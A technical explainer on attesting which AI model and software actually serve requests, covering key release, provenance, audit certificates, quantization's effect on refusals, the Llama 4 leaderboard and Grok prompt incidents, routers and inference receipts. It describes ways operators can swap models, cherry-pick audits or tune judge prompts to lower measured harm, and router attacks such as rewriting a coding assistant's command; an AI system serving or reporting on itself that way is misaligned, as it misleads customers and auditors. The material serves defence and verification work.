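C8s gives each workload an identity based on the code it runs. An ordinary cluster relies on its management software to identify each pod, but here the customer controls that software and could make it report false identities. The release policy specifies both the container image and the arguments that start it. A pod with a different image, or with the same image and different arguments, can get the encrypted weights but not the key. The containers that fetch secrets start before the one that will use them, which adds a complication.

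NVIDIA's Kubernetes version also requires more than a launch measurement. Its evidence covers the CPU, the GPU, the virtual machine, the workload and the rules for running that workload, which NVIDIA calls the runtime policy.

### Attestation and provenance

Microsoft says a verifier should check two things before it releases anything valuable. The first is attestation, which shows whether the runtime, meaning the machine and the software that will run the model, is acceptable. The verifier should also check the provenance of the components loaded into the runtime, to decide whether they are acceptable given where they came from and how they were built. These components include the weights, the descriptions of tools the model can use, and the indexes it searches for information.

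Both the server and the weights need checking, because an approved server can load poisoned weights (altered so that the model misbehaves), and sound weights can run on a compromised server. In WCM, the list of accepted measurements covers the runtime. An optional link to OpenSSF Model Signing, the specification for publishers' signatures, covers part of the weights' provenance.

A signature addresses only part of the problem because it shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. An intruder in the training system could have altered the weights before the publisher signed them. Microsoft's answer is to treat the build system as another runtime with its own evidence, and to trace the chain back to hardware that the verifier accepts. For a language model, that could mean attesting the clusters that trained and fine-tuned it, a far larger task than attesting one server.

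Provenance matters especially to a customer who receives encrypted weights. The customer can't open the files, so it can only test the model's answers and rely on the builder's statements about what the files contain.

### What the owner and the user learn

A successful key release gives the model's owner strong evidence that the weights can be read only on the machine that received the key. That machine had a genuine TEE and had started approved software, and no other machine could open the sealed message. This assumes that the approved software doesn't leak the weights and that nobody has extracted the hardware's signing key by a physical attack. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature looks the same whether it came from the authorized chip or from a thief with the chip's key.

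A user learns much less from key release, because a machine that is allowed to read one model can still run another. Suppose a company licenses model A and offers it to its own customers. The company's server passes attestation, receives the key and loads model A. The company then switches the same software to model B, a cheaper open model that needs no key. The broker's record is still accurate and the server can still renew its lease, but customers who pay for model A now get answers from model B.

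Whether the company can switch models without changing the launch measurement depends on the approved software. NVIDIA's architecture allows the server to fetch encrypted weights after it has started, so the measurement need not include them. If the software accepts any model file, the measurement stays the same after a switch. NVIDIA says both parties can verify that inference runs in the approved environment, but this does not prove which weights are loaded. In NVIDIA's virtual machine version, the provider writes the image and blocks logins, so the platform operator has little opportunity to substitute a model. The provider could still do so by supplying different weights or a different image.

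Key release is even less informative when the model's owner also runs the service, as with most commercial APIs, because the owner could then control the policy, the broker and the server. The check would still help the owner protect its weights from a rogue employee or a cloud provider, but users would have no independent party in the exchange. They also wouldn't see the evidence, which would contain the broker's nonce rather than one they had supplied.

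To prove to users which model is running, the approved software must accept only the weights that the manifest identifies. It could hash the decrypted weights and compare the result with the manifest before serving requests, or use a measured root hash, as Modelwrap does. Users would then need the manifest's fingerprint of the weights and fresh evidence, tied to their own connection, that the server is running that software.

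Encryption can help verify which model is running. Authenticated encryption adds to each file a tag that only someone with the key can compute, so software that loads only files with a valid tag will reject an ordinary open model. But the owner has the key and can encrypt any weights it likes. If the owner uses one key for several versions of a model, an operator may also be able to load an old version in place of a new one without failing the check.

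## What counts as the approved model when it keeps changing?

A harmless fix and a hidden backdoor both change a file's hash, as they do with device firmware, so a person or organization has to decide whether to accept the new hash. A sensor's maker may have to decide a few times a year, and can send the new hash in the signed manifest that comes with a firmware update. The operator of an AI service may have to decide every week, for several parts of the build at once.

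### Counting the approved builds

Suppose a company serves one base model at two precisions, 16-bit and 4-bit. It has an adapter for each of three kinds of customer and a system prompt for each of four products. It also releases a new version of its inference server every week. Every combination is approved.

If the evidence contains a single hash of the whole build, the verifier needs 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 reference values for each server release. With a separate hash for each part, it needs 2 + 3 + 4 + 1 = 10.

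| | One hash for the whole build | A separate hash for each part |
|---|---|---|
| Values for one server release | 24 | 10 |
| Values after 52 weekly releases | 1,248 | 61 |
| New values for each server release | 24 | 1 |
| New values for a fifth system prompt, with one release in use | 6 | 1 |

An operator would normally withdraw old releases, so the lists need not grow this long. With two releases in use during a rollout, the longer list holds 48 values and the shorter one holds 11. The shorter list is also easier to review, because the reviewer sees one changed server program rather than 24 unfamiliar hashes.

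With separate lists, however, the verifier accepts any mixture of approved parts, including mixtures that nobody has tested. Suppose the company tested its third adapter only at 16-bit precision. Four of the 24 combinations, those that pair this adapter with the 4-bit weights and any of the four prompts, are then unapproved even though each of their parts is on a list. To reject them, the verifier needs an extra rule that allows the third adapter only with the 16-bit weights.

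The evidence also has to show the parts separately, as a TPM's event log does. Modelwrap's launch measurement combines everything into one value, but a verifier with the configuration file can check each entry and confirm that the file's hash matches the measured hash.

Many system prompts include the date or the user's name, so a hash of the full prompt would change daily or differ between users. The operator can instead measure the template, with those details left blank. The measured software then has to restrict what can go into the blanks, since a long enough "user name" could contain new instructions.

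### Signed releases and public logs

The simplest way to publish reference values is a signed release, which is a list of the hashes of a build's parts signed by the responsible party. In Bicakci's design for grant evaluation, the funder signs a manifest containing the hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and runtime when it adopts its evaluation policy. The funder also records the manifest in a transparency log so that it can't later change what counted as the correct configuration.

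A transparency log is a public record that its operator can extend but not rewrite without detection. The log is a hash tree, like the one that Modelwrap builds over weights, except that it keeps growing. Its operator regularly signs the current root and can supply two kinds of proof:

- An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree. For a log with a million entries, it takes about 20 hashes.
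- A consistency proof shows that a newer tree contains all of an older one, so nobody has removed or edited an entry in between.

If every verifier requires an inclusion proof, a company can't get a build accepted by one customer without leaving a record that everyone else can find. The log's operator could still show different trees to different people, so independent monitors need to compare the signed roots. Someone also has to examine the entries, because the log can contain bad builds.

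A withdrawn build also stays in the log, so verifiers need a separate, current list of what they accept. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes a way to do this using the file hashes that Linux can record on a running system. The verifier's policy can allow a range of versions of a program and deny those with known severe vulnerabilities.

This leaves open who should approve a new value. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the agency under scrutiny also maintains the manifest, and would prefer a regulator, a standards body or a consortium to maintain it. That custodian would have to approve new values quickly for a service with weekly releases.

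### Reproducible builds and signed lineage

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. A verifier can then calculate the reference value instead of accepting the publisher's, and read the code to see what the value stands for. With closed software, as Imamura puts it, the verifier learns only that "something with this digest is running".

An attestable build partly closes this gap. Hugenroth and colleagues proposed the method in 2025, and Imamura builds on it. A TEE compiles the secret source code and signs a statement containing the hash of the source and the measurement of the finished program. Outsiders see neither the source nor the program, but they know that the program was compiled from that source.

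Model weights have no practical equivalent of a reproducible build. Repeating a large training run would cost too much, and parallel arithmetic on many GPUs can round differently between runs. Derived models are easier to reproduce because a step such as quantization takes minutes. If the parent model and the method are public and the method always gives the same output, anyone can repeat the conversion and compare hashes.

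For a private parent model, the conversion can run inside a TEE. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), a design from the University of Cambridge, the developer sends an encrypted model M to a TEE. The TEE decrypts it, quantizes it to produce M_q, hashes both, and signs the pair:

evidence = Sign(hash of M, hash of M_q)

The signed pair goes into a transparency log as a link in the model's lineage, the record of which model came from which. A publisher could instead sign a statement that M_q came from M, but a customer would then have to trust the publisher to be honest and to have picked the right files. With the TEE's evidence, the customer has to trust the hardware and the conversion program, which outsiders can inspect.

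Lineage tells the customer how somebody made a model, but not whether the new model behaves like its parent.

### Certifying a property

A bank that uses an AI service may not care which of 24 builds answers, as long as the build has passed a given test. Property attestation gives the verifier evidence that the build passed, instead of a list of its files. Asokan, in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, traces the idea to a 2004 paper by Sadeghi and Stüble, who argued that a relying party cares about a computer's properties, not its exact configuration.

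AI developers already publish claims about their models' properties in model cards, which Asokan compares to nutrition labels, but readers have to take the developer's word for the scores. Asokan and colleagues built Laminator, which trains or tests small classifiers inside a TEE and signs the result. Their later system, *PAL*M*, does this for large language models, using a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor with TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

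In PAL*M, when someone requests an operation such as fine-tuning or a benchmark, measured software in the virtual machine runs it and hashes its inputs and outputs. The processor then signs these hashes together with the operation's name and a fresh challenge. If the operation used the GPU, the evidence also includes the GPU's report. The model and the data can stay secret because the verifier needs only their hashes.

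For Llama 3.1 8B, the measured overheads were:

| Operation | What the evidence links | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Parent model, training data and settings to the new model | 0.2% or 1.4% |
| Quantization | Parent model and method to the smaller model | 4.8% |
| Evaluation on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | Model and test questions to the score | 2.5% or 11.2% |
| Chat session of 50 prompts | Model, prompt and earlier conversation to the response | 11.4% |
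| A single prompt | Model and prompt to the response | 66.4% |

Where the table gives two figures, the lower is for a dataset that fits in protected memory and the higher is for one that the software reads from disk as needed. *PAL*M*'s abstract puts the overhead of common operations below 11%, but two of these results are slightly higher.

The percentages are shares of the total time, so they understate the slowdown. The single prompt took 14.5 seconds without PAL*M's measurements and 43.3 seconds with them, almost three times as long. Nearly all of the extra time went to hashing the weights, which happens only once per chat session. The baseline also ran in a confidential virtual machine, so the figures leave out the time added by confidential mode itself.

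Training software reads records from disk in random order, and an ordinary hash would give a different result for each order, so datasets on disk need a fingerprint that doesn't depend on order. PAL*M turns each record into a number, multiplies the numbers together and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime. For example, if three records become 3, 5 and 7 and the prime is 101, the product is 105 and the remainder is 4, whatever order they are read in. Each record's number also depends on its position in the dataset, so a dishonest host that supplies a different record from the one the software asked for will change the result.

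Evidence from several operations can form a chain. Suppose a company fine-tunes a base model, quantizes the result, tests the quantized model and then uses it to answer a customer. The model hash recorded at the end of each step must match the one recorded at the start of the next. A customer who checks the whole chain knows which base model the company started from and that the test score belongs to the model that answered.

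PAL*M's evidence for a single answer has no separate entry for a system prompt. If the operator adds a system prompt, the measured software has to include it in the prompt it hashes, or the chain will not cover it. The inference receipts of Duddu and He cover the system prompt explicitly.

### Running a safety audit inside a TEE

Schnabl and colleagues designed Attestable Audits for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. The developer wants to keep the weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the developer can't train the model on them.

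1. The developer may first have a TEE quantize the model and sign the link between the two versions, as described above.
2. The developer and the auditor each send encrypted files to a new TEE, one the model and the other the test. The TEE runs the test and signs the result with the hashes of both. The result goes into a public log.
3. Later, another TEE serves the model to users. It downloads the audit evidence, hashes the weights it has received, and shuts down if they don't match. Each answer comes with a signed record that covers the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

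The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary cloud GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues report 21.7 times, but by their own prices that figure is for a CPU without the enclave, and adding the enclave more than doubles the cost.

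A version with confidential GPUs was expected to bring the overhead down to as little as five times. PAL*M's later results on an H100 suggest measuring and signing add far less.

Imamura's similarly named Attestable Audit is a separate design, mainly for closed software. One TEE builds the program from source, and another runs audits on the same source, such as a search for security flaws. The two certificates contain these items:

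build certificate: hash of source, hash of build settings, measurement of program

audit certificate: hash of source, hash of build settings, audit settings, verdict

The audit certificate also includes a hash of any private material that the audit used, such as a formal proof. The verifier checks that the source and build settings match in both certificates, and that the program's measurement matches the one the running server reports. These checks let the verifier connect the audit's verdict to that server without seeing any code.

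For a language model, Imamura proposes skipping the build step and auditing the weight file directly, for example by benchmarking the model's resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in text the model reads). An open-source server would hash the weights it loads and add the hash to its evidence. Imamura has not built this version. The prototype checks a Python script for security flaws inside an Intel SGX enclave, so it demonstrates the certificate but not a model audit.

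Imamura also points out that a developer can run many audits and show only the favorable ones. A certificate means that a particular test gave a particular result, but other tests may have failed. A customer or regulator should therefore specify the test in advance. Schnabl and colleagues' public log could also help if it includes the failures.

Many safety tests use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared 12 versions of the judge's instructions and found that the measured rate of harmful answers from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. A developer who could choose the wording could cut the measured rate by almost two-thirds without changing the model. The certificate should therefore specify the judge model and its instructions as well as the test questions.

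### Does the result survive quantization?

Attestable Audits lets a developer test a quantized model and deploy the full one, because it treats the smaller model as a valid approximation. The TEE can prove that the quantized model came from the full one, but whether the test result carries over has to be tested empirically. The same question matters just as much when a company tests the full model and then serves a cheaper version.

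Quantization usually preserves a model's general ability well. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) summarizes a study by Kurtic and colleagues with more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models. An 8-bit floating-point format caused no measurable loss, an 8-bit integer format caused a 1% to 3% loss, and a 4-bit format often did about as well as the 8-bit ones. At 4 bits, the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model shrink from 140 GB to 35 GB, which fits on one GPU.

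Refusals of harmful requests are less reliable. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and precision across six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, answer quality held steady or improved while refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The worst case was a version of Llama 3.2 1B made with GPTQ, a common 4-bit method. Its quality score rose by 8 points and its refusal rate fell by 68.

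The quantization method mattered as well as the number of bits. Seven of the nine cases came from GPTQ and AWQ, another 4-bit method, but none came from the 4-bit format of GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. A certificate that lists only "4-bit" would therefore be too vague.

A change to a model can also affect some safety properties more than others. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B with 300 prompts per benchmark. With simple 4-bit quantization, the model went along with requests to deceive 53.7% of the time, up from 42.7%, while its score on a test of truthfulness barely changed. Its compliance with harmful requests rose from 14.7% to 19.0%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

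Quantization doesn't always make a model less safe. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts through Llama 3.1 8B at each of three precisions. A classifier judged 2.0% of the answers toxic at 2 bits, 2.4% at 4 bits and 2.2% at 8 bits.

Nobody can yet predict which models will lose their refusals, so the safest policy is to test each quantized version. PAL*M's attested run of MMLU on an 8-billion-parameter model took about eight minutes. At that rate, running one such test on all 24 builds in the earlier example would take a little over three hours. Audits that rely on human testers would be much harder to repeat every week.

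### Does it survive a new prompt or wrapper?

Changes around the model can matter too, as the system prompt instruction in the Claude Code case showed. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested larger changes by running six leading models directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times and combine the results. Each scaffold adds its own prompts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a system prompt.

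Across 60,112 evaluations, two scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than 2 points. The third, which splits a question into pieces for separate calls, lowered it by 7.3 points. Much of that drop may come from the test itself, because splitting the question often removed the multiple-choice options.

The averages also combined opposite effects. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so an auditor couldn't have corrected for the scaffold by subtracting a standard amount. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

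Sometimes the tested property comes from software outside the model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores because a filter in each company's API blocked the harmful prompts before they reached the model. A certificate that tied those scores to a hash of the weights would be misleading unless it also covered the filter, because the same weights might score much lower without it.

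### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights. Its announcement cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score, which put Maverick in second place, belonged to what Meta called an experimental chat version, not the model people could download.

LMArena responded a few days later in a public statement, saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customized model optimized for human preference. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it first ranked about 32nd.

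Attestation could have exposed the difference on the day of the release if LMArena had required evidence of the weights behind each entry and published their hash beside the score. Anyone could then have hashed the downloaded files and found that the two hashes didn't match. Under Schnabl and colleagues' design, a server running the downloadable weights could not have presented the experimental version's result as its own.

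A hash mismatch alone would not have shown that anything was wrong, since a quantized copy of the same model would also have had a different hash. Evidence of lineage could have shown that Meta had fine-tuned one version separately, but not that it did so to win votes. Meta had also disclosed that the tested version was experimental, so its evidence could have been accurate. The dispute was over whether the score applied to the released model, and LMArena needed a clearer rule on that as well as better evidence.

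### Grok's changed instructions

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found a new instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, wrote on X that an employee had made the change without asking for confirmation, and the company reversed it.

It happened again on May 14. According to xAI, somebody made an unauthorized change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time to the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said the change had bypassed its code review. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

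The weights need not have changed in either case, so a hash of the weights would have shown no difference. If the measured configuration had included the prompt, the altered version would have failed its first check against the approved list. But if the approved software had loaded the prompt from a database after startup without measuring it, the attestation evidence would have stayed the same.

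The result would also have depended on the employee's access, since someone who could bypass code review might also have been able to sign a new reference value. Requiring two people to sign each new value and recording it in a public log would have made this harder and shown when it happened. But the log would have contained only a hash, so outsiders would have needed the published text to see what the instruction said.

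Publishing prompts on GitHub supplies that text but doesn't prove that the bot uses it. Attestation could show that it does if the evidence included a hash of the prompt. People who read Grok's replies on X don't connect to its server themselves, so each reply would also need an inference receipt that they or a monitoring group could check.

A third incident, in July 2025, would have been harder to catch because it came from xAI's own update rather than an unauthorized edit. Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler, and xAI traced the problem to an update of software upstream of the bot that added outdated instructions to the prompt. The instructions stayed in use for 16 hours. If xAI had approved the update's measurement as part of the release, every attestation check would have passed.

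## What goes wrong when many customers share routers and servers?

A sensor measures its own firmware and signs the measurement with its own key, so the machine that proves its state is also the one that does the work. An AI service spreads the work over many machines, which may belong to several companies. A customer can check one server's evidence and then get an answer from another.

### The route of one request

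Suppose an app requests an open-weight model through OpenRouter, an aggregator that sells access to many providers through one API. Rašić (2026), in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, puts its catalog at more than 600 models from more than 80 providers. The attested machine and the machine that answers can come apart at five points:

1. The aggregator picks a provider, for instance the cheapest or the fastest. The next request may go to a different provider, to which the first one's evidence doesn't apply.
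2. The provider may pass the request to another company instead of running the model itself. Its attested server is then only a relay.
3. A load balancer, which spreads requests over a provider's servers, picks one of many replicas, each running its own copy of the model. The customer may have checked a different replica.
4. Inside the replica, the model may span several GPUs. The evidence may cover the virtual machine but not every GPU.
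5. The answer returns through the same companies. Any company that can read it can also alter it or substitute another model's answer.

Ordinary web encryption doesn't close these gaps because it protects only one hop at a time. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, explain that a router ends the customer's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider. The router can therefore read the whole exchange, and the customer can't tell whether it returned the provider's exact answer.

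### What buyers know about the machines behind a router

From July to November 2026, HD Moore and a team at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained bait, such as a unique web address and a login key for an empty Amazon cloud account. Anyone who used the bait revealed which prompt they had read. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports breaches at three providers, none of which knew about the theft until the team told them. *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026), a German blog post, notes that some stolen keys came from requests that a provider had refused before any model ran. The thieves were therefore reading requests as they entered the provider's system, and evidence from the model server alone would not have revealed the theft.

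Some requests also reached companies the customer had never heard of. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language summary by the anoni.net community, requests sent through an aggregator often pass through more than one relay, and each relay can read the full prompt and answer. The team also found a resale marketplace where the lowest bidder takes the request and can read it in a log. The report didn't name the marketplace or link it to OpenRouter. The sellers the team traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. A buyer has little way of knowing what hardware or weights such a seller uses.

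OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced the company's response on November 22. OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew zero-data-retention status, a promise not to keep prompts or answers, from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's offer of one model), some of them only as a precaution. The company said that nobody had breached its own systems, but it was still checking network paths to find out where providers might be forwarding requests to third parties, so even the aggregator did not know every machine that handled its customers' requests.

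Using a TEE did not exempt a provider from these problems. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that the removed providers apparently included Phala, which runs only TEE-based inference. OpenRouter didn't name the three removed providers, but its list of provider notices links to an incident report from Phala.

The reports concern data handling and don't show that any provider served the wrong model. But a customer who doesn't know which company ran a request can't know which weights that company used.

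### Putting the router inside a TEE

Xie and colleagues built AEGIS, a router whose operator can't read the traffic. Only the code that carries requests and answers runs inside a TEE, an Amazon Nitro Enclave. Login checks, billing and the choice of provider account run on the ordinary host.

A small program on the customer's side verifies the TEE's evidence before sending the prompt, as Cohere's proxy does. The TEE forwards the prompt unchanged to one of the addresses built into its measured image. The host can choose among those addresses but can't add new ones.

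This stops a router from quietly downgrading the model. In one test, AEGIS forwarded the customer's original request even though the host's routing data named a different model. It also blocked four attacks that succeeded against an ordinary router, including rewriting a command that a coding assistant was about to run and searching the traffic for passwords.

The cost is low for short requests:

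| Situation | Added time (median) |
|---|---|
| Small request, same relay code without a TEE | 3.7 ms |
| Small request, AEGIS | 5.7 ms |
| 1 MB request, AEGIS | 52 ms |
| 4 MB request, AEGIS | 183 ms |
| Opening an attested session, once | 12 ms |

The 2 ms that the TEE adds to a small request is negligible, because a call to a real model took about a second in the same study. The trusted code is 851 lines, which is short enough to review. One AI coding agent found eight of the ten security violations planted in a small test version, and another found all ten.

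However, AEGIS assumes the provider is honest, and it doesn't check which model the provider runs. One of the three services in the tests was OpenRouter's API. AEGIS can deliver a request there unchanged, but OpenRouter then picks a provider that the customer hasn't checked. Xie and colleagues suggest that the relay could require evidence from the next machine and forward requests only to an approved machine, but they haven't built this.

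If the provider itself runs a TEE, the customer can instead encrypt the prompt so that no router can read it. In the arrangement Miller describes, a reseller passes the encrypted prompt to a proxy inside the provider's TEE, which decrypts it and hands it to the model server. The customer doesn't have to trust the reseller with the text, but this requires the provider's cooperation, whereas AEGIS works with providers that offer no attestation.

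### Binding a session to the machine that gave the evidence

An encrypted prompt still has to reach the right machine. Servers usually address this by including their public key in their evidence, as Cohere's vault does. If a load balancer sends the prompt to a machine without the private key, that machine can't read it. AEGIS instead puts a hash of its connection certificate in the evidence. When the researchers swapped in another certificate after the check, the connection failed before the other machine received any request.

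*Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, 2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of binding evidence to an encrypted connection. None stopped a diversion attack, in which the customer verifies a legitimate server but ends up encrypting data to a malicious one. The evidence identifies the software but not the server's location, so a compromised machine elsewhere can take the intended server's place. The weakness affected Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, among other products. A list of approved hardware, like Apple's ledger for Google Cloud, might reduce the risk if the customer's device also checked which machine had produced the evidence.

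#### One policy for every replica

Suppose a provider has 50 replicas and one of them still runs an old build. A customer who checks one replica at random has a 2% chance of finding it. If the customer then sends 20 requests and the load balancer assigns each at random, the probability that the old build answers at least one is

1 − (49/50)^20 = 0.33

The provider can prevent this by requiring every replica's evidence to meet the same policy before the replica joins the pool. The provider can enforce this rule with keys in two ways.

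With a shared key, as in Cohere's vault, any replica that has passed attestation can answer a request. This suits a busy service because the load balancer can move requests freely between replicas. But the customer has to rely on the key-sharing software to apply the policy, and an intruder who steals the key from one replica can read traffic meant for all of them.

If each replica has its own key, only the replica that the customer checked can decrypt the request. A stolen key then exposes less than a shared one would. But if that replica fails or becomes overloaded, the customer has to verify another one before continuing.

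The policy must also be narrow enough to exclude other versions of the model. If it accepts both the 16-bit and the 4-bit version, replicas of both will pass and the customer may get an answer from either.

Mixed hardware makes a single policy harder to write. Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues*, so each kind of server would need its own reference values. Anthropic also splits its models across tens of chips or more, so evidence about one chip would cover only a small part of the hardware that produces an answer.

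#### Keeping the session on attested GPUs

When a model spans several GPUs, the measured software should attest each GPU before using it and open a separate encrypted link to each. A replacement GPU doesn't have the keys for the old link, so the software has to attest it first. If the set of GPUs changes during a session, the software can end the session or give the customer new evidence.

The load balancer also has to send follow-up requests to the same replica. In AEGIS, the customer's program accepts only the verified certificate for the rest of the session. If the TEE restarts with a new certificate, the program has to verify the new one. Otherwise, it doesn't repeat the check, much like Cohere's proxy.

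### The Attested Inference Receipt, field by field

A verified session protects the customer while it lasts, but an auditor checking months later needs a record of which machine gave which answer. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a common format for these records, called inference receipts. A typical receipt is smaller than 1 kB.

The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, meaning its author submitted it to the IETF and no working group has adopted it. Its second revision dates from July 2026 and expires on January 6, 2027. Its intended status is "Informational", so it would not become an internet standard even if the IETF published it in its present form.

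A receipt has 16 required fields and two optional ones:

| Field | Contents | What the customer can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Name of the issuer | Only a list of expected names |
| `iat` | Time when the answer was finished | Nothing independent; the server's clock supplies it |
| `cti` | A unique 16-byte receipt number | Earlier receipts, to reject duplicates |
| `eat_profile` | Identifier of the receipt format | The published identifier |
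| `eat_nonce` (optional) | A nonce from the customer | The nonce that the customer sent |
| `model_id` | The model's name | Nothing |
| `model_version` | The model's version label | Nothing |
| `model_hash` | Hash of the model's files | A known hash of the approved files |
| `model_hash_scheme` (optional) | The method for computing that hash: one file, several joined files or a manifest | Nothing; the customer needs it to repeat the calculation |
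| `request_hash` | Hash of the request | The customer's copy of the request |
| `response_hash` | Hash of the answer | The customer's copy of the answer |
| `attestation_doc_hash` | Hash of the hardware's signed evidence | The evidence itself, which the customer obtains separately |
| `enclave_measurements` | Measurements of the TEE's software | The measurements in that evidence |
| `policy_version` | Label of the operator's policy | Nothing |
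| `sequence_number` | Count of receipts since the last restart | Nothing |
| `execution_time_ms` | Time taken to answer | Nothing |
| `memory_peak_mb` | Highest memory use | Nothing |
| `security_mode` | "production" or "evaluation" | Nothing; a customer in production should reject "evaluation" |

Tsyrulnikov classes 12 of the 18 fields as self-asserted, because the only evidence for them is the server software's own report. A signature on the receipt shows that the software wrote these values but doesn't show whether they are true.

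Software could load a cheaper model and copy the expected model hash into the receipt, and the customer's comparison would still succeed. The hash is good evidence only if the attested software computes it from the weights it loads, which the customer has to establish by reviewing the software. In the first version of the draft, from March 2026, Tsyrulnikov called this field "the cryptographic binding between the receipt and a specific model artifact", but the July revision states that the field alone doesn't prove that anyone loaded or ran those files. Even a correctly computed hash identifies the files on disk, and the server may quantize the weights after reading them.

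The receipt's signing key also has to be tied to the TEE. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the server puts the public key into the evidence that the hardware signs. On Intel TDX, the server puts a hash covering the key, a nonce and several other values into a 64-byte field of the processor's report. Without this link, an attacker who extracted the signing key could pair it with another server's evidence. The server software chooses which optional registers to list, so the customer should insist on the ones that identify the application.

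A fully checked receipt still leaves several gaps:

- The hardware evidence usually dates from startup, which leaves a time-of-check gap.
- The receipt covers the CPU's TEE but not the GPUs. The customer has to check their evidence separately.
- The system prompt and the sampling settings have no fields of their own. Tsyrulnikov lists both as candidates for a later version.
- An operator can withhold a receipt, and the remaining ones won't reliably reveal the omission.

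Receipts can also be trusted only if the software that signs them has not been compromised. In November 2026, an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source inference engine, to run code on a server belonging to NEAR AI, a company that sells confidential inference. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the intruder could have observed requests on that server, including those in confidential mode. If such a server issued receipts, an intruder who gained access to the signing key could produce false ones with valid signatures.

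The only full implementation described in the draft is a demonstration by Tsyrulnikov's own company, Cyntrisec. It performs the complete check on Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. On Intel TDX, the receipt points to one piece of evidence while the key binding is in another, so the company treats those receipts as signed logs, not as proof of what ran inside a TEE. The receipts it issued on a server with an H100 covered only the CPU side. So the full check doesn't yet work on the hardware that runs large models.

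### AEX: signing the relation between request and answer

An AIR receipt covers one model on one machine, so it can't show what a chain of routers did to the request before it reached that machine. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) addresses this by proposing a signed attachment to ordinary API responses. The issuer, which may be the model's provider, a trusted gateway or a TEE, signs a hash of the request together with a hash of the answer. The customer recomputes both hashes, and a mismatch shows that somebody changed the request or the answer on the way.

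Legitimate gateways often change requests too, for example by filling in default settings or adding policy text. AEX allows for this in two ways. First, the customer chooses which top-level parts of the request the signature must cover. The signature can also cover the absence of a part, so a gateway can't insert a setting the customer left out. Second, a trusted gateway can sign a record linking the request's hash before the change to its hash afterwards. These records form a chain from the customer's request to the one the provider executed. Similar records can cover changes to the answer.

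Many services send an answer in pieces as the model writes it. AEX combines the pieces into a running hash, much as a TPM extends a register:

new = H(old || H(position, piece))

The starting value comes from the request's hash. The issuer signs the final value, so removing, reordering or altering a piece makes verification fail. The issuer can also sign intermediate values, so the customer can trust the first part of an answer if the connection breaks. Intermediate signatures work only for an unmodified stream, because the provider's signature doesn't cover text that a gateway has rewritten.

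If the customer accepts only the model developer's signature, a reseller that substitutes a cheaper model can't produce that signature for the cheaper model's answer. But AEX offers no protection if the developer makes the substitution. Guan states that AEX doesn't prove which weights or hardware produced the answer, or that the provider added no hidden prompt. AIR does include a hash of the model and a link to hardware evidence. The two could work together, with a TEE as the AEX issuer.

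Guan's prototype ran on one computer with a simulated model. Verification took a median of 0.5 ms for an ordinary answer and 1.5 ms for a streamed answer that a gateway had changed. The cryptography therefore seems to take little time, but the test doesn't show how AEX would perform across real providers.

### When the intended model gives worse answers

None of these methods guarantees that an approved server works properly. In August and early September 2025, Claude's users complained of worse answers, and Anthropic traced the problem to three overlapping faults in its infrastructure. The company said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but customers could not check this claim.

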